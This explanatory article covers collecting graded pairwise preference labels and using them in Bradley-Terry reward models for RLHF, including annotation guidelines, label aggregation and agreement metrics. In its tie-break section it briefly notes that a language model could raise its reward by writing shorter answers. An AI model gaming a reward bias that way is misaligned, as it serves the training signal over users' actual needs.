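# Graded pairwise preferences: collecting "slightly better", "better" and "much better" labels and using them in Bradley-Terry models

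## Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

In a graded pairwise preference, a person reads two AI responses to the same prompt, picks the better one, and says how much better it is, usually by choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better". AI developers collect these judgements to train language models (systems that produce text) to give answers that people prefer. Most of this training uses statistics from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and takes in only wins and losses, not the size of each win. How much grades can add therefore depends on how much we can already learn about the strength of preferences from wins and losses alone, which is quite a lot in some settings and very little in others.

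### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference dataset is a list of comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) represents each comparison as a prompt, two responses from the language model being trained, and a label that is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. This binary label records only which response the annotator preferred, while a graded label also records how strongly they preferred it.

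Developers use the dataset to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. They usually build it by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into the reward. Training normally runs through the comparisons only once, because further passes cause overfitting.

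The reward model then scores responses in place of the annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm updates the language model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, rejection sampling, generates several responses per prompt and trains the language model on the highest-scoring ones.

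When one chooses among responses to a single prompt, only the order of the rewards matters, because any transformation that preserves the order picks out the same best response. Sun and colleagues argue on this basis that a reward model only has to get the order right. But RLHF maximises the average reward over many prompts, so the size of the rewards matters too, since a large gain on one prompt can outweigh small losses on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tested whether training makes such trade-offs by following 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore does trade worse results on some prompts for better results on others,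 and the implied sizes of the preferences determine which prompts get worse.

### The probability, the loss and the gradient

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and a taster can handle only a few samples before fatigue sets in. The model gives each item i a positive worth πᵢ and sets the chance that a judge picks i over j at

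P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Reward models use the same formula on a logarithmic scale. If the reward of response A is r_A = log π_A, then dividing top and bottom by π_A gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(d),

where d = r_A − r_B is the reward gap and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

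Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(d) over the dataset, where d is now the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The loss is small when the reward model ranks the pair as the annotator did, and large when it confidently ranks the pair the other way.

The gradient shows what each comparison does during training. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so

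d/dd [−log σ(d)] = −σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / σ(d) = −(1 − σ(d)).

A gradient descent step pushes the reward of the preferred response up and the reward of the other down, each with strength 1 − σ(d). This is the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator did not choose, so the push is strong when the label was unlikely under the model and close to zero when it was expected.

| Reward gap d | P(preferred response wins) | Loss −log σ(d) | Push 1 − σ(d) |
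|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two features of the push in the last column matter for grades. First, it depends only on the current gap and the direction of the label, so a trivial improvement and a vital one get the same push of 0.50 when both pairs have a gap of 0. Second, it never reaches zero, so another win always pushes the gap slightly higher, however large it already is. Only an opposing label, from another annotator or on a similar comparison, can keep the gap from growing.

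### Where zero lies, and how long a unit is

Only gaps enter the formula. Add 10 to every reward and each d stays the same, and so do all the probabilities and the loss. In most preference datasets both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so one could even add a different constant for each prompt without the data objecting. A reward of 4 means nothing in isolation, and a 4 on one prompt against a 2 on another does not by itself show that the first answer is better. (Some developers shift the rewards afterwards so that a set of reference answers averages zero. This is a convention and changes no prediction.)

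The size of one unit of reward depends on an assumption about noise, which Sun and colleagues state explicitly. Every response has a fixed true reward, each annotator sees it with some personal error, and the annotator picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, the chance of picking A is exactly σ(d). The standard deviation of that distribution is about 1.8, so a reward gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of annotator noise. Doubling both the true rewards and the noise would produce the same choices, so no amount of binary data could distinguish the two cases.

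If the noise is normal instead, the result is the older model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve matters little. In either model, a reward gap measures how reliably a preference shows up despite the noise.

### Strength from repeated comparisons

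Binary labels can therefore reveal the strength of a preference, although no single label records it. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 prefer A. Inverting the formula gives a gap of d = log(73/27) = 0.99. If 95 had preferred A, the gap would have been log(95/5) = 2.94. Noise reverses weak preferences more often than strong ones, so the rate of reversals measures strength. The measurement is still rough. With 73 wins in 100, an approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.55 to 1.44.

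Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters chose the second version over the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, which implies a gap of log(112/28) = 1.39. Fitting all four versions together changes the gap to 1.57, because the fit also uses the first and second versions' results against the others. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the fitted worths put the third ahead by 0.47, which predicts that it would win about 62% of the time. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model, but it could not check the prediction for this pair.

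How often an item is chosen can be a misleading measure of preference strength when annotators differ in taste rather than in attention. In an example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley repeats, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data show no clear difference between the diets, but a separate test finds that the judges disagreed. The first diet's pooled result of 8 in 20 combines one judge's strong preference against it with the other's fairly strong preference for it, although it looks like a mild preference against it.

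### When each pair gets one judgement

Preference datasets for language models rarely contain such counts. According to Sun and colleagues, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. In theory, the number of random pairings needed to estimate N separate rewards grows at least as fast as N log N. Public chatbot arenas, where users vote between the answers of two systems, collect far more comparisons per system. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 systems and more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 for each system. With that many comparisons, the classical method works as Bradley described it.

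With one win and no losses, the frequency formula gives log(1/0), which is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state a general condition, due to Lester Ford, under which the estimated strengths are finite. For every way of splitting the items into a first and a second group, some item in the second must have beaten some item in the first at least once. Bradley shows what happens when this condition fails by altering his taste test so that two of the versions always beat the other two. The worths of the losers drop to zero, and the data no longer determine how far apart the two groups are. He thought such cases were unusual in applications, but in a dataset where each response is compared only once, with one opponent, every pair fails the condition.

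Reward models avoid this problem because they do not estimate each reward separately. The network computes the reward from the text, so responses with similar features get similar rewards, and training on one pair also changes the rewards of other responses. Statisticians had done the same for sports teams since the 1970s, predicting a team's strength from known characteristics instead of fitting it from that team's results alone. The reward gap then depends on how often one kind of response beats another across all pairs of that kind. For example, a correct sum might beat a wrong one in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, all on different prompts, and a polite answer might beat a curt one in 600 of another 1,000. A network that can recognise both kinds of difference will settle near a gap of 2.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second, although no pair occurs twice.

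Sun and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. If the true reward varies smoothly with the features, and the network comes close enough to the best fit, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. The proof is less reassuring for a finite dataset with rare kinds of pair. If only five comparisons concern drug doses and the safer answer wins all five, the data cannot distinguish a reward gap of 2 from a gap of 6, and the network will infer the gap from pairs it treats as similar. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) state in *ResponseRank* that, without a strength signal, standard RLHF must get strength entirely from the model's generalisation between comparisons.

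Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies would measure the wrong thing even if they were known perfectly. Suppose the responses in one pair differ by an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Annotators choose the better response nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same large gap. The objection seems right, because the model measures gaps in units of annotator noise, and a difference can be easy to see without being important.

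They also prove that no algorithm with access only to directions can always find the most preferred language model. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, worth 100 units, and another improves the style on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons to one. The theorem is limited because it assumes labels without noise, which removes the upsets that the Bradley-Terry model uses to measure strength. The spelling example is the better argument because it does not need that assumption.

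### What a grade adds to one comparison

The probability σ(d) that an annotator prefers A rises with the gap d between A and B, so a single binary label favouring A is never evidence against a large gap. A gap of 6 explains the label better than a gap of 0.5 does. If the annotator adds "slightly better", and annotators tend to keep that phrase for close calls, a gap of 6 becomes a poor explanation. With binary labels alone, evidence against such a large gap has to come from upsets in other comparisons. A "much better" label makes a gap near zero unlikely.

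Grades also give information about pairs that nobody judged. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a response A that is strongly preferred to C but only weakly preferred to B. The grades imply that B is better than C, because the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B. The direction of the two preferences alone would not settle this. When each response appears in only one comparison, the gain is less direct, because the inference depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

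Grades on a three-level scale rank the strength of preferences but don't measure it. Whitfill and Slocum make this point about rating scales in general, so they asked annotators how much money an improvement would be worth to them. The wording doesn't imply that "much better" is three times "slightly better", even if the dataset stores them as 3 and 1, and every loss that uses grades must assume something about how far apart they are.

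Using grades this way assumes that they follow the gap between the two items' scores. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) starts with an example in favour of grades, in which one user strongly prefers item 1, another slightly prefers item 2, and binary votes produce a tie. The paper then proves that, with enough users and a ranking method that counts results, discarding the grades recovers the true ranking more accurately. This is because, in its model of how people answer, the gap affects which item wins, but given the winner, the chance of each grade is the same whatever the size of the gap. Such grades contain no information about the gap beyond which item won, so including them in the count only adds noise.

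## Choosing the levels and defining them for annotators

Collection has to start with definitions of labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", because whether grades follow the reward gap depends on how annotators interpret them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the definitions used for a dataset of 7,118 graded comparisons, which NVIDIA collected through the annotation company Scale AI.

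### Three grades and their rules

Each annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then rates each response separately on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The annotator then compares the two and picks one of seven options. Three favour Response 1, with the values −3 (much better), −2 (better) and −1 (slightly better), and three favour Response 2, with the values 1, 2 and 3. There is no 0, so an annotator who finds two good responses equal still has to choose one.

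The seventh option, "neither response is valid", is for pairs where both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. In the published example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the responses give 8 pm and 10 pm. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

Annotators weigh four criteria in a fixed order: instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity. When the criteria conflict, the higher one should decide. A format that the user asked for counts as an instruction, so leaving out a requested table is a more serious fault than an untidy layout. The strength of the preference then follows these rules, here in condensed form:

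| Grade | When annotators should choose it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and the responses do not differ in instruction following or correctness. |
| Better (2) | One response is clearly better but the other is still appropriate; or both are correct and one is clearer or better formatted; or the better one has faults and the other fails completely. |
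| Much better (3) | One response is correct and the other is not; or one follows all the instructions and the other does not; or they differ greatly in readability. |

Some pairs are easy to grade. If a user asks how many kilometres are in 5 miles, and one response gives 8.05 while the other gives 3.1, the first is much better.

Suppose a user asks for three vegetarian dinners and a shopping list. Response A suggests three suitable dinners but omits the list, and Response B explains the health benefits of vegetarian food without suggesting any dinners. A is "better" because it follows some of the instructions and B follows none. If A had included the list, it would have been "much better". A grade that follows the reward gap should change in this way, since A has improved and B has stayed the same.

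A third pair falls on the border between "slightly better" and "better". Both responses give the same correct pancake recipe, but one numbers the steps and the other runs them together in a paragraph. "Slightly better" covers minor differences in clarity and formatting, and "better" covers pairs where both answers are correct but one is clearer or better formatted. This pair fits both definitions, so two careful annotators could grade it differently without either making a mistake.

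An annotator who learned from the published examples would have trouble telling "slightly better" from "better". In the "slightly better" example, the preferred answer about photosynthesis has better formatting and some additional facts. In the "better" example, the preferred answer about renewable energy has some additional information.

### Tying grades to ratings

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) revised the rules for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. A response whose only advantage is clarity must now be significantly clearer or better formatted to be labelled "better", so the numbered recipe would probably be only "slightly better".

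The revision also fixes how small errors are graded. Suppose two biographies of Marie Curie are equally good, except that one dates her first Nobel Prize to 1904 instead of 1903. Read literally, the rules in *HelpSteer2-Preference* grade the accurate biography "much better", because one answer is correct and the other isn't. The revised rules reserve that grade for cases where the worse answer has a major mistake. Annotators should also consider the overall impact of the errors instead of counting them. For example, an answer that names the right winner of the 2024 European football championship beats one that names the wrong winner, even if the first gets the date and the city wrong.

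The largest change connects the grades to the helpfulness ratings that annotators give each response on a scale from 1 to 5. A response is slightly better if its rating is at most 1 point higher, better if it is 1 or 2 points higher, and much better if it is at least 2 points higher. Software can then catch some mistakes, such as when an annotator rates two responses equally but calls one much better. But the ranges overlap, so a difference of 1 or 2 points still allows two grades.

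Grades tied to ratings may only repeat the ratings, but the two seem to have overlapped heavily even in the earlier dataset, which didn't have the rule. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons therefore add most where the ratings are tied. In those cases, the new rule lets annotators choose either response but fixes the grade at "slightly better".

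Different groups of annotators may use the grades differently even when the rules are detailed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the general, science and coding comparisons cluster around "better" in both directions, while the multilingual ones cluster around 0 after averaging. Scale AI handled the first three groups and a company called Translated handled the multilingual one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their annotators differently. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because, like those in the 2024 dataset, they came from an older collection of user conversations.

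Neither explanation is enough on its own. Scale AI also supplied the annotations for the 2024 dataset, which cluster around 0, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. A "better" from one group may not mean the same as a "better" from another, so pooling their grades without comparing how they use the scale is risky.

### A tie-break that favours short answers

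Under both sets of NVIDIA guidelines, annotators who cannot separate two responses on any other ground should choose the shorter one and label it "slightly better". This rule gives annotators a simple way to resolve a forced choice, but it may also train the reward model to prefer short answers.

Suppose three annotators all think that two responses are equally good. If each picks a side at random, there is a 75% chance that they split two to one. Their average score is then a third of a point in one direction, which rounds to 0, and NVIDIA leaves such pairs out of reward model training. If all three follow the tie-break and choose the shorter response, the average is a full point, and the pair enters the training data as a preference for the shorter response. Because the tie-break makes annotators agree on pairs where they have no preference, the filter doesn't remove those pairs.

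Suppose that 10% of the training pairs are ties of this kind and that length makes no difference in the rest. The shorter response then wins 55% of all comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(55/45) = 0.20. That is small compared with the gap for a factual error, but it favors the shorter response on every prompt, so a language model could increase its reward by writing less.

Some developers might welcome a push toward shorter answers, because other parts of the process reward length. Two of the three winning answers in the published examples won partly for their extra information. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 31.2% of the annotators' written justifications contain words about length or detail, although that count includes praise for short answers as well as thorough ones. Even so, a developer who wants shorter answers would do better to make brevity a stated criterion than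 to rely on the tie-break. A random tie-break or an "equally good" option would avoid favoring shorter answers in ties.

### The scales of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Other developers have asked for the strength of a preference in different ways. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's annotators compared summaries on a nine-point scale of how confident they were that one was better than the other. The instructions listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the original post to matching its style. Annotators gave more weight to the qualities near the top of the list, but they had no fixed rules for trading one off against another and learned to do so through practice and feedback.

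The researchers then set a separate threshold for each annotator, since one person's 7 might not mean the same as another's. Above the threshold, they expected the annotator's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used the thresholds to choose which comparisons to test reward models on. When they also removed the less confident labels from the training data, the reward models became less accurate, so those labels were still useful, though less so than the confident ones.

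OpenAI's annotators for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) rated each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked all the responses to the same prompt, without grading pairs. Subtracting the ratings would give a preference strength for each pair, but Wang and colleagues had comparatively poor results when they trained Bradley-Terry models on preferences derived from ratings. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time don't attend to the differences that would decide a direct comparison.

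In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic recorded preference strength and largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference strength and treated the rest as wins of equal weight. OpenAI's result for summaries is evidence against this kind of filtering, though it may not apply to conversations or to a different scale.

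Meta used four grades for its Llama 2 chat models: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators always had to choose one response, but they could use the lowest grade to mark the choice as nearly arbitrary. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta again collected four grades for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded all comparisons with the bottom two. Meta therefore used the grades only to decide which comparisons to keep.

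### Three meanings of "slightly better"

These scales differ in what they measure as well as in how many points they have. "Slightly better" can mean that the difference in quality is small, that the annotator is not confident about which response is better, or that only a narrow majority of people would prefer it. The meanings often coincide, because small differences are hard to see and people disagree about them. But they can also come apart, as in these invented pairs:

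| Pair | Difference in quality | Annotator's confidence | Share of people who would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical letters, except that one contains a spelling mistake | Small | High | Nearly all |
| Two drug doses, one of them dangerous, judged by someone who cannot check them | Large | Low | Nearly all pharmacists, perhaps half of the general public |
| A rhyming poem and one in free verse, judged by someone who dislikes rhyme | Large to this annotator | High | About half |

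The letter without the mistake is "slightly better" if the grade measures quality, but "much better" if it measures confidence or agreement. For the drug doses, the grade is "much better" if it measures quality and "slightly better" if it measures confidence. If it measures agreement, the grade depends on who is asked.

Many scales mix these meanings. Meta's lowest grade for Llama 2 combines a negligible difference with being unsure. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the zero level in its model of graded preferences both for responses that an annotator finds approximately equal and for pairs that leave the annotator unsure. An annotator who picks that level for the drug doses adds an apparent tie to the data, even though one of the answers could harm a patient.

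The best meaning for the grades depends on what the reward should measure. The share of people who agree is closest to what a Bradley-Terry reward gap already measures. But Whitfill and Slocum object that this gap can be as large for an obvious spelling mistake as for dangerous medical advice. Grades can correct this only if they measure the difference in quality, because grades that measure confidence or agreement have the same problem.

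Low confidence is still worth recording, but in a separate box from the preference label. An annotator could then mark one dose as much better and also note that this was a guess, and the developer could send that pair to a pharmacist.

### Defining a grade as a share of the population

Liu and colleagues propose to remove the vagueness by defining each label as the percentage of the population who think the first response is better. The percentages are 100% for "better", 75% for "slightly better", 50% for "same", 25% for "slightly worse" and 0% for "worse".

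This definition is useful because the training loss can use the numbers directly. A share of 75% corresponds to a reward gap of log(75/25) = 1.10, so there is no need to guess how far apart the grades are. You can also check the definition by showing a pair to a hundred people and counting how many prefer each response.

The proposal assumes that annotators are right on average. If 80% of people prefer a response, annotators' estimates should average 0.80, although each estimate may be wrong. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

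The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people in the contest could see the ox, but annotators would have to guess the population's opinions from their own. If most annotators overestimate how many people share their taste, averaging their answers will not remove the error. Binary labels avoid this problem because each annotator reports only their own preference.

The assumption would also fail if annotators knew the shares exactly. Suppose 90% of people prefer a response. The nearest label is "better", so every annotator would choose it, and the average would be 100%. To average 90%, 40% of the annotators would have to choose "slightly better" and 60% "better", but they would have no reason under the guideline to split this way. The overestimate matters in a Bradley-Terry model because a share of 100% implies an infinite reward gap.

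Annotators can apply criteria like NVIDIA's by looking at the two responses, checking the facts, checking whether each response follows the instructions, and comparing the layout. Such criteria can also specify that a spelling mistake makes the other response only "slightly better", even if everyone notices the mistake. But they give the loss no numbers to use, and they build in the developer's view of what matters, such as putting instruction following before correctness.

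It seems better to give annotators criteria for the grades and measure agreement separately. A developer could take a sample of pairs from each grade, ask many more people which response they prefer, and count how often they agree with the original choice. For example, 65% might agree when the grade is "slightly better" and 90% when it is "much better". OpenAI did something similar when it set thresholds that tied each annotator's confidence scale to a measured rate of agreement with the researchers.

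### Whether to allow ties

Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely at small differences. They also cite survey research from 2000 by McCarty and Shrum, which found that forced rankings separated people's preferences more finely than ratings did. That study supports comparing over rating more than banning ties. The consistent preferences between equally rated responses are more relevant, since they show that annotators can often separate two responses that look equal at first. These preferences do not show that the same annotators would have chosen a tie if they could.

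The scale forced annotators to choose a better response, but a few of their written justifications claimed that both were equal. Combining the annotations also produced ties in 22% of the samples, which had an overall preference of 0. Wang and colleagues excluded these samples from training because they took an average near zero to indicate low confidence.

Liu and colleagues argue that discarding ties wastes information, because a tie is direct evidence that two responses are equally good and should get the same reward. If the reward model's current gap between them is 0, a forced label pushes the gap by 0.50 in an arbitrary direction, while a tie that counts as half a win for each response doesn't push it at all. If the model wrongly has a gap of 3, the tie pushes it back towards 0 with a strength of 0.45. Forced labels would have the same effect on average, but with a lot of noise.

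The case for ties is therefore strongest when each pair gets only one annotator, because the developer can't tell a random forced choice from a weak but real preference. With several annotators per pair, a forced choice loses less information. People who see no difference will tend to split, unless a tie-break rule makes them agree, and the developer can treat the split as a tie.

An "equally good" option should not also serve as "I can't tell", because only "equally good" is evidence that the gap is small. A "neither response is valid" option similarly combines pairs that are equally bad with pairs in which one response is slightly less wrong, and it removes both from the comparison.

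### How many levels

More levels record finer differences, and a developer can merge two grades later but can't split one. But each additional grade creates another border that needs a rule, and the pancake recipe shows how easily even one border can become vague. A scale with many points and few definitions mostly leaves each annotator to decide where the borders are, which is why OpenAI's separate thresholds were a sensible way to use nine points.

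Extra levels sometimes change little in the final result. *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018) describes a system for summarising students' course feedback. Online workers compared summaries on a five-point scale, from "strongly preferred A" through "no preference" to "strongly preferred B". When the researchers ignored the difference between "strongly" and "slightly", leaving three points, most of the statistical conclusions about which systems were better stayed the same. The exception was a comparison between two versions of their own system, where the difference was not significant on one dataset but was significant on two others.

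This is limited evidence for reward models. The researchers wanted to know which system was better on average, and direction alone can show that given enough comparisons. A reward model often has only one comparison for each pair, so the grade can add more information.

The number of levels should also fit how the developer plans to use them. If the grades only decide which comparisons to keep, as they did for Llama 3, two levels would be enough. Three make sense if the loss will treat each grade differently and the guidelines can define both boundaries between grades. A fourth is worth adding mainly when it has its own purpose, such as marking nearly arbitrary choices when annotators cannot choose a tie.

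## Collecting, combining and checking the grades

Careful annotators can grade the same borderline pair differently, so some developers have several people grade each pair and then combine their labels. The combining rule determines which disagreements remain in the reward model's training data and affects how reliable the dataset looks.

### From several labels to one grade

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Scale AI gave each pair to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Wang and colleagues then reduced their labels to a single grade:

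1. They removed any "neither response is valid" labels. Between these and skipped tasks, fewer than 10% of the pairs had under three usable labels.
2. They kept the three labels that were closest together.
3. They dropped the pair if those three labels spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of pairs.
4. They averaged the three labels and rounded to the nearest whole number.
5. They dropped the pair if the result was 0, which removed another 22%.

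This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. The 22% appears to be a share of the 9,125 pairs that Wang and colleagues later listed for this dataset, so the two filters together removed about 30% of the collection.

The first two sets of labels below are examples from the paper, and the other three are invented.

| Labels | Three kept | Spread | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
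| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Dropped for its spread |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Rounds to 0, dropped |
| −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | Response 2 is better (2) |
| 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.33 | Response 2 is better (2) |
| −3, −3, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2.00 | Response 2 is better (2) |

The last three sets produce the same training example, although the annotators disagreed in very different ways. For 1, 3, 3, the result is "better", which nobody chose. For −3, −3, 1, 2, 3, two of the five annotators thought Response 1 was much better, but the result doesn't reflect their labels.

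This will happen to any divided pair with five labels. At least three of the five must favour the same response, and three labels on the same side can't span more than 2 points, so the spread filter never removes the pair. With four labels, a pair labelled −3, −3, 2, 3 would fail the filter. Adding a fifth label can therefore make a pair look settled when the developer would otherwise have dropped it as too divisive.

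The pipeline for *HelpSteer3-Preference* is mostly the same, but a single "neither response is valid" label removes the whole pair. If each annotator chose that option 5% of the time, independently of the others, this rule would remove 14% of pairs with three annotators and 23% with five. Real annotators probably choose it for the same bad pairs, so the loss should be smaller. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an alternative for conversations in which the model uses tools such as a search engine. When both messages have major problems, the annotator edits one of them and the conversation continues from the corrected version, without discarding the work already done.

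### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Simple percentage agreement works badly for grades, because it treats "slightly better" against "better" as no less of a disagreement than "much better" in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which squares the distance between two labels and compares the result with chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same pair) / (average squared difference if the labels were matched at random).

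A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose one annotator labels four pairs −2, −1, 1, 2 and another labels them −2, 1, 1, 2. They differ only on the second pair, by 2 points, so the average squared difference is 4/4 = 1. Comparing every label from the first annotator with every label from the second gives an average squared difference of 5, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

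Now suppose that the second annotator's labels are −2, −1, 1, −2. The two again disagree on one pair out of four, but this time by 4 points. The average squared difference is 16/4 = 4, the chance value is still 5, and kappa falls to 0.2. (Some software counts steps on the scale instead of subtracting the values. As there is no 0, −1 and 1 are then only one step apart, and the first example scores 0.9.)

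The raw labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Kappa rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest labels and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they dropped the zeros. They conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement.

### How the filters raise the score

The filters improve the score partly by removing the labels that disagree. Suppose three annotators grade every pair by rolling a die with the faces −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Kappa would be about 0 before filtering. Three labels that favour different responses can pass the spread filter only if each is −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to 0. After both filters, the three labels on each remaining pair therefore favour the same response. Two labels on the same pair have an average squared difference of 1.33, compared with 9.33 for labels matched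 at random, so kappa is 1 − 1.33/9.33 = 0.86.

Annotators who never read the responses would thus score almost as high as the paper's 0.878. The filters would remove 75% of their pairs, compared with about 30% in the real collection, but this comparison is rough because pairs with five labels always pass the spread filter. The raw 0.489 is the best evidence that the annotators agreed, and it shows real but limited agreement.

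*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports lower raw scores: 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, after converting each annotator's helpfulness ratings into preferences. Direct comparisons of largely the same HelpSteer2 responses gave 0.489, which suggests that people agree more when they compare responses than when they rate them, though the scales also differ.

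Kappa is also higher when annotators use the ends of the scale more, because this increases the difference expected by chance. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kappa is 0.896 for the general comparisons and 0.857 for the multilingual ones, but the multilingual annotators may have disagreed no more than the others did. The general grades are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.04 against 1.70. Together, these figures imply an average squared difference of roughly 0.87 for the general comparisons and 0.83 for the multilingual ones. These estimates are approximate because the standard deviations describe the combined grades.

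### Distribution, order and ratings

Counting how often each grade occurs can reveal a level that annotators hardly use. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, about 22% of the combined grades were 0, 33% were "slightly better" and 45% were one of the two stronger grades, so annotators used every part of the scale.

Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. With more than 7,000 decided pairs, this gap is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that the response people read last makes a stronger impression. The helpfulness ratings also favour the second response, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but they can't settle which explanation is right because the same annotators gave them. Showing annotators a sample of pairs in both orders would help separate the effect of order from the quality of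 the responses.

Most of the gap, 3.7 of the 5.1 points, comes from the weakest grade. The second response is labelled "slightly better" in 18.5% of comparisons and the first in 14.8%. This fits an effect of reading order, which should matter most when the responses are close. The damage is limited because a reward model scores each response without knowing its position, so it can't learn to prefer the second one and the order effect mainly adds noise to the labels.

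The average grade over a whole dataset can miss this kind of bias, so each group of comparisons needs its own check. The overall average in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is −0.003, almost exactly balanced. But the coding comparisons average −0.128, in favour of the first response, and the other three groups average slightly in favour of the second.

The correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings is a limited check on the grades, because annotators gave both in the same sitting and much of the correlation comes from which response they preferred. It would still be high if they had chosen the better response honestly and then picked a grade at random. The breakdown by grade is more informative: 58.0% of the slight preferences came with a rating difference of one point, while 93.4% of the strong preferences came with a difference of three or four. The grades therefore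 rise with the differences in the annotators' own ratings, as they should.

Another check is to ask the same person to judge the same pair twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side for 34 of the 46 pairs they had called "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6%).

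This pattern is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish it. Approximate 95% intervals run from 61% to 87% for "much better" and from 41% to 77% for "slightly better". The scale also had an "about the same" option, and moving to it counted as a change, so random answers would have matched only 40% of the time. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" judgements for their reward model, 291 of the 673 preferences. A larger retest would be worthwhile because it would measure how much of the disagreement is noise. Differences in taste between annotators can't explain why people contradict their own choices within three days.

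### Annotators who use the scale differently

Two annotators can agree on which response is better in every pair and still give different grades. Suppose one calls 60% of pairs "slightly better" and 10% "much better", while another calls 20% "slightly better" and 40% "much better". A pair will get a lower grade from three people like the first than from three people like the second. The grades used to train the reward model then depend partly on who happened to grade each pair.

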